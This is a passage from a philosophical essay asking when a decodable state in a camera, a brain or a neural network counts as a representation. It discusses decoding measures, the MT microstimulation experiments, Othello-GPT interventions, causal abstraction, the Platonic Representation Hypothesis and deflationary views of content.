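Premise 1 is not even roughly true here, because the finished picture contains edges that never reached the sensor. The part of premise 2 about simply storing what came in is false, but $R$ is still zero. Even if the model makes a random choice, that choice adds no information about the house beyond what was already in the blurred image. Premise 3 is true of the individual phone, which doesn't improve by taking pictures, but its maker trained the model before installing it. As for premise 4, the model has a designed function, and this kind of training usually also sets a standard for error by comparing the model's output with a sharp original.

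An 8 in the picture where the house has a 3 therefore seems to be a mistake in a fuller sense than lens flare is. The light that reached the sensor was compatible with either digit, and the model produced the wrong one. But the phone only saves the picture, and it is the person looking at it who might act on the error. A toad that mistakes a twig for a worm acts on its own mistake by snapping at the twig.

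## Brains and neural networks: when a decodable state counts as a representation

A toad can't tell us what it takes an object for, but a neuroscientist can record its brain activity while it looks at things and try to work out from the recording alone what was in front of it. Machine-learning researchers do the same with the internal states of artificial networks. This is called decoding, and when it succeeds, researchers in both fields often say that the state represents the stimulus. By that standard, the state of a camera's sensor also represents the scene in front of the camera, because the scene can be decoded from it.

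### What a decoder can read from a camera

A decoder is a program that learns from states paired with the right answers, then gives answers for new states. One of the simplest kinds is a linear decoder. Given an image, it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. After training on a standard collection of 60,000 scanned handwritten digits, such a decoder names about 92 per cent of new digits correctly (guessing would get 10 per cent), even though the scanner that produced the images makes no use of which digit was written.

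Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate several things that neuroscientists look for when they say that a brain response $r$ represents a feature $s$. With $n$ for all the other features of the situation, three of them are

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r|s)}{H(r|s)}$$

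Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high if an observer can infer the feature from the response, and decoding is a test of this. Specificity is high if little besides the feature changes the response. Invariance is high if other features make no difference to the response once the feature of interest is fixed.

Suppose a street contains either a cab or a bus, with equal probability, in one of 1,024 equally likely combinations of position and lighting. A camera stores a different picture for each of the 2,048 cases, so $H(r) = 11$ bits, one of which gives the type of vehicle. By comparison, a detector outputs only "cab" or "bus" and gets 5 per cent of cases wrong at random.

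| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera's pixels | 1 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | 0 |
| cab-or-bus detector | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

The camera does better than the detector on sensitivity, the measure that corresponds to decoding. Processing can preserve or lose information about the scene but can't add any, so no later stage of a visual system can be more sensitive to the scene than the sensor that feeds it. Pohl and colleagues point out that later stages of the visual cortex are more specific to complex features, such as an object's category, and more invariant to simple ones. Specificity and invariance separate the detector from the raw picture. But a phone that finds faces could score well on both, and neither depends on whether the detector's output affects anything.

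Another response is to limit what the decoder may do. Baker and colleagues describe the common practice of counting information only if a linear decoder can read it, on the assumption that the next group of neurons could read it too. Their standard example of information in an unusable format is the retina's output, which contains the identity of the object in view but needs much more processing before a simple decoder can read it.

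A camera's pixels often have the same problem. Suppose one pixel has the value +1 for a white cab, −1 for a black cab and 0 for the grey road. To detect both cabs, a linear decoder with weight $w$ and threshold $b$ would need $w > b$ and $-w > b$. This requires $b$ to be negative, so the decoder would also detect a cab on the empty road. Squaring the pixel value first would solve the problem, but a linear decoder can't do that. By this standard the pixels don't represent cabs, but they do represent handwritten digits fairly well and whether it is day or night almost perfectly. Restricting decoders to linear ones therefore still lets the camera count as representing easy things, though not hard ones.

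Whether a decodable state counts as a representation also depends on who has the decoder. Baker and colleagues note that a person's brain contains a very good decoder for their own retina, so one could say that the retina represents objects for its owner and not for an eavesdropper. They compare this to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read. People and some software can decode the pixels in an image of a cab, but an ordinary camera can't.

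Decoding can also pick up the wrong feature. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, an experimenter looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose red apples are ripe and whose green ones are not. A response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. To rule that out, the experimenter needs to include some ripe green apples and check whether the response still carries information about ripeness among apples of one colour.

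### Evidence that the system uses the state

A state can be informative, relevant to the task and easy to read, and still have no effect on behaviour, like a node in an evolved agent that no gate takes as input. In the apple experiment, activity might spread from the area that guides the choice to a neighbouring area that plays no part in the choice. Pohl and colleagues therefore add a fourth dimension, functionality, which concerns what the response causes and which decoding cannot establish.

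Researchers can get partial evidence without interfering with the brain. A flat projection of a rotating transparent cylinder can appear to turn either way, and viewers see the direction flip although the display does not change. The activity of neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion, predicts which direction a monkey will report. A camera filming the same display would record nothing that corresponded to the flips. But the MT activity might only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

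In an experiment published in 1992, Daniel Salzman, William Newsome and their colleagues dealt with this by changing the neurons' activity directly. Neurons close together in MT tend to prefer the same direction of motion. The researchers placed an electrode among neurons that preferred, say, upward motion. They then showed a monkey a cloud of dots in which only a small fraction moved together, either up or down, and the monkey reported the direction with an eye movement. On half of the trials, in random order, a weak current stimulated the neurons while the dots were on the screen.

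They ran 139 such experiments. In 89, the current changed the monkey's choices by more than chance would explain, and in 86 of those the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. At a 5 per cent significance threshold, chance alone would have produced about seven significant results, split between the two directions. If the current had only distracted the monkey, the monkey would have made more mistakes in both directions. Pohl and colleagues report that damage to MT in monkeys and magnetic suppression of the corresponding area in people specifically impair motion perception.

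This is good evidence that the monkey uses the activity of these neurons to judge motion, but it is less clear whether it is evidence of representation. John Krakauer and William Ramsey object, according to Sprevak and Fallon, that neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much by calling such a state a "causal mediator", a step on the path from stimulus to behaviour.

The governor of a steam engine illustrates the objection. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and close a valve, which cuts the steam and slows the engine. If someone pushes the arms outwards by hand, the engine slows down as though it had been running too fast, which is what we would expect if the arms represented speed. Yet Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, reports that William Bechtel and Anthony Chemero think a representational reading of the governor is appropriate,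 while Ramsey and Lawrence Shapiro think it isn't. A camera also passes a crude version of the test, because adding charge to a photosite changes the file.

Krakauer and Ramsey want the evidence to include how more complex operations use the state. For the monkey, one could change how it must respond to the direction it sees. Suppose it learns to press the left lever for upward motion when a tone sounds and the right lever when there is no tone. Stimulating an "upward" site should then make the monkey more likely to press whichever lever is currently correct for upward motion. A mere link between the site and one movement would not have this effect. The governor could not pass a test like this because its arms do only one thing.

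Researchers can change any internal state of an artificial network. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small language model trained on Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. The training data contained no boards or rules, only lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network learned to predict a legal next move, and only about one prediction in 10,000 was illegal. A decoder could then read from its internal states whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for an untrained network.

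To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its internal states partway through the calculation until the decoder read one disc as having the other colour. They then let the remaining layers run and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so it could not have appeared in the training data, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

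The network therefore does more with its "board" than pass it on. The first decoder was not linear, so it may have computed some of the board state itself. But Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that a linear decoder also succeeds if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by colour as the first decoder did.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases a general account of computation on such interventions. Roughly, a system carries out a computation if changing its internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding quantities in the computation. For example, a network that adds three numbers may do so by adding the first two and then the third. Given 4, 5 and 6, it answers 15. A researcher then runs it on 1, 2 and 7, finds the state that is supposed to hold the sum of the first two numbers, 3,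 and copies that state into the run on 4, 5 and 6. If the network does add the first two numbers first, it should now answer $3 + 6 = 9$.

The test's value depends on the mapping between states and quantities. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models whose weights were still random and which could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a flexible enough mapping, interventions on these models still had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time. Cummins's adding machine raises the same problem, because it also multiplies if the interpretation is chosen freely. Researchers can reduce the problem by allowing only simple mappings and by fixing the mapping on some inputs before testing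 it on very different ones. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that these questions are best studied in the context of generalisation and prediction.

An ordinary camera fails this kind of test, because changing a stored picture doesn't affect the next one, but a phone that focuses on faces passes. If someone inserts a face on the left of the live image, the lens moves to focus on that part of the scene, even though only a wall is there.

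### The dispute over the word

Many neuroscientists do not separate these kinds of evidence when they use the word "representation". *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025) records a discussion of the problem among five researchers. The discussion began with a survey by two of them, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, who sent at least 12,000 emails and received about 800 answers from neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. In one of the survey's scenarios, a person in a scanner sees faces, cars and blank screens, and some brain area responds. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the activity was about the stimulus, carried information about it or represented it.

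In Favela and Machery's survey, respondents readily said that a brain area reacted to a stimulus or processed it. When asked whether the activity represented the stimulus or was about it, many chose the middle of the scale. They were also very reluctant to say that an area that normally responds to faces misrepresents a house when it responds to one. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is unclear, because researchers commit themselves to little by using it. They also concluded that it is confused, because it fails to distinguish representations, such as a map that can misrepresent a city, from natural signs, such as smoke, which can't misrepresent fire.

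Rosa Cao, a philosopher and former neuroscientist, thinks that people in different subfields may each use the word "representation" confidently in a sense that the survey did not capture. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Richmond (2023) also calls the survey's conclusion premature, because it rests on the assumption that a concept has a legitimate role in brain science only if it sorts neural activity neatly into representational and non-representational.

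John Krakauer, a neuroscientist and stroke neurologist, was the most impatient with how the word "representation" is now used. He has no doubt that mental representations exist, because he sees patients lose them. Some can no longer picture a shape, although their language is intact. He objects that neuroscientists use the same word for a correlation between neurons and a stimulus, and then think they are close to explaining what his patients have lost. He thinks the choice of word depends on the prestige of the brain area. A sensor in a muscle correlates with the muscle's length, but few people say that it represents anything. When someone finds the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, people call it a representation.

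Egan offered a kinder explanation, that calling a state a representation lets researchers describe it as accurate or inaccurate. This connects a complicated causal account with the ability they set out to explain, such as picking up a cup without knocking it over. Researchers don't need to describe states this way to explain digestion. Cao would let each field keep its own usage, as long as people don't switch between senses and treat a promised explanation as one they already have.

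In the discussion, Krakauer said that a closed laptop contains no Word document, only information that can become a representation when someone opens and uses it. Machery replied that a map of Paris is still a map of Paris if he buries it in his garden. Cao said that a stored item counts as a representation if the system has an established way of retrieving it in a usable form. On Krakauer's view, a full memory card in a drawer represents nothing, while on Machery's it still represents something, like the buried map. A camera does have an established way of retrieving its pictures, as Cao requires, but it shows them on a screen for a person to use.

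Fallon, Ryan and 14 other researchers describe the wider disagreement in *What are we talking about?*, which introduces a series of essays in The Transmitter. Recent recordings have found activity related to an animal's actions, choices and level of engagement all over the brain, even in early sensory areas. If correlation were enough for representation, almost every part of the brain would represent almost everything the animal does. In the essay's other example, cells in the circuit that produces the rhythm of walking correlate with the position and speed of the legs, but the circuit can drive the legs without having to represent them. The group does not agree on a definition of "representation" and instead proposes a catalogue of the word's meanings, so that researchers can say which one they are using.

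A later essay in The Transmitter separates signals from representations. The circuit behind the knee jerk only has to respond when a muscle lengthens, and doesn't need to make that information available to the rest of the nervous system. Vision does need to share its information, because an animal may have to weigh what it sees against its hunger, its memories and other circumstances. This distinction is sensible, but availability alone would not exclude a camera, whose processor passes the same pixel values to the screen, the file and often the autofocus. The essay also requires the information to guide flexible behaviour in new circumstances, and an ordinary camera shows very little such behaviour.

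### When two networks agree

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks' internal states grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one has learned from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared model of the reality behind the pictures and the text.

To compare two networks, researchers give them matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and measure how similar the internal states within each network are for each pair of inputs. If the state for a cab is more similar to the state for a bus than to the state for a cat in both networks, the networks match on those three inputs. Researchers don't need to translate one network's states into the other's, because they measure similarity only between states of the same network.

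Such scores can be high by accident, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. One cause is the number of values that a network uses to describe each input. If two networks describe $n$ inputs with $d_x$ and $d_y$ unrelated random values of unit variance, the total squared covariance between them is not zero but, on average,

$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

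Gröger and colleagues repeated comparisons that used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, and the widest networks used about eight values for every pair. Larger networks therefore looked more alike partly because they were larger. The other cause is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 chances for a good score.

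The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and repeat the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated pairs exceed only 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 looks respectable, but if the threshold is 0.35 the corrected score is only about 0.08.

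Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. On another, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They also measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network are among its ten nearest in the other, which by chance would be about 1 per cent. The correlation between this score and capability stayed near 0.85 after correction. So the models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not be purely between local and global structure.

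Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even real agreement would not show what the states are about. Similarity scores depend only on how states vary with inputs, so they do not address the disjunction problem. They say that to learn what a network represents, researchers have to find the states that carry content, explain how these contribute to success and failure at a task, and work out what the rest of the network does with them.

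Landau and Keren are right about this, but they misdescribe the result they cite in support. They present it as a proof that larger models have more accidental correlations with "target properties", but Gröger and colleagues compared models with one another, not with properties of the world. They showed that researchers had overestimated how much models agree, which is a separate question from what that agreement would mean.

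Two systems can match closely without representing the cause of the match. If two cameras of the same model sit side by side and photograph the same 1,024 scenes, their files will match in which scenes are near neighbours, in the distances between scenes and in nearly everything else. The match will hold up against any number of comparisons with shuffled data. The scenes caused both sets of files, which is enough to explain the match. A common cause may also explain why models trained on pictures and models trained on text come to agree. That would be an interesting fact about the models and their data, but it would not show that the models represent the cause.

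### Doubts about a sharp line

So far, it seems that the monkey and the Othello network pass the test of use and the ordinary camera fails it. Several philosophers doubt that passing this test shows that a state has content.

Egan accepts that the states neuroscientists find are real and have effects, but treats their content as a gloss on a causal theory that does not need it. On her view, the purpose of the explanation settles the content. A biologist who studies how frogs live in their surroundings can say that the famous cell in the frog's eye represents flies, while one who studies how the eye works can say that it represents small dark moving things, and neither description is more correct.

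This account doesn't settle whether the camera represents anything, because Egan restricts it to explanations of cognitive abilities. She thinks intuitions about governors and toy cars are a poor guide to such explanations. An engineer explaining how a phone detects faces might well find it useful to say that some state represents a face, and Egan would presumably see no deep question about whether it really does.

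The best reply is that frogs and cameras differ in some ways that do not depend on anybody's explanatory purposes. A frog whose cell fires at pellets goes hungry whatever the biologist is studying, and nothing comparable happens to a camera that photographs a model cab. Egan can agree, since the hunger is part of the causal theory, not the gloss. But then the causal theory already distinguishes frogs from cameras, and a deflationist can accept nearly everything in the case against the camera except the claim that content is what the camera lacks.

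Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further. In a passage that Egan quotes, they argue that theories of representation can't account for content using only "informational covariance" and devices whose biological function is to respond to it. They call this the hard problem of content, and they recommend that we stop attributing content to basic forms of cognition. Their broader view is that content begins with language and shared social practices.

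They would therefore agree that the camera has no content, but they would say the same of the frog's cell and the monkey's MT neurons. On their view, content can't distinguish an animal's vision from what a camera does, so the difference would have to lie in how the animal engages with its surroundings. This is close to what Brooks thought about his robots.

Hutto and Myin's premise about covariation is hard to dispute, as two cameras can illustrate, but something added to covariation might still produce content. When an electrical current makes a monkey report upward motion in dots that are moving down, the monkey gets the answer wrong because of a state that normally helps it get the answer right. Hutto and Myin can call this a failure of action rather than a false claim about the dots. But they have to explain how human ancestors whose states had no content built practices that have it.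 If social practice can supply a standard of correctness that wasn't there before, it is not obvious why natural selection or learning could not supply a more modest one. Egan answers that they overlooked the option of keeping content and treating it as a gloss.

Others think that representation is common and not very puzzling. *Neural Representations Observed* argues that representations in the brain are as real as neurons, since experimenters routinely observe and manipulate these representations in the laboratory. Baker and colleagues find that machine learning researchers use the term so loosely that even the camera's file counts as a representation.

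Corey Maley's position, as Sprevak and Fallon summarise it, also seems to allow that cameras represent. He argues that a photograph is an analogue representation, like the column of a liquid thermometer but with more dimensions, and that both work by preserving a structure shared with the thing represented. Marstaller and colleagues need not disagree, since a photograph can represent something for its viewers without representing it for the camera.

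The most liberal view is difficult to refute, because its defenders can accept every fact about what cameras do and don't do with their pictures. But it gives us no name for what researchers found in the most informative experiments. Salzman and his colleagues already knew that one could read the direction of motion from MT, as one could from a film of the dots. They needed the 139 electrode experiments to find out whether the monkey was relying on MT.

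A more moderate liberal requires a state to guide something but does not require learning, flexibility or a mind. On this view, the governor's arms represent the engine's speed and an autofocus represents distance, but the stored picture still represents nothing for the camera. Ramsey would class both devices with the firing pin. The moderate liberal can reply that calling a state a representation adds a standard of accuracy, since the autofocus can register the wrong distance to the cab even when every circuit in the camera works properly.
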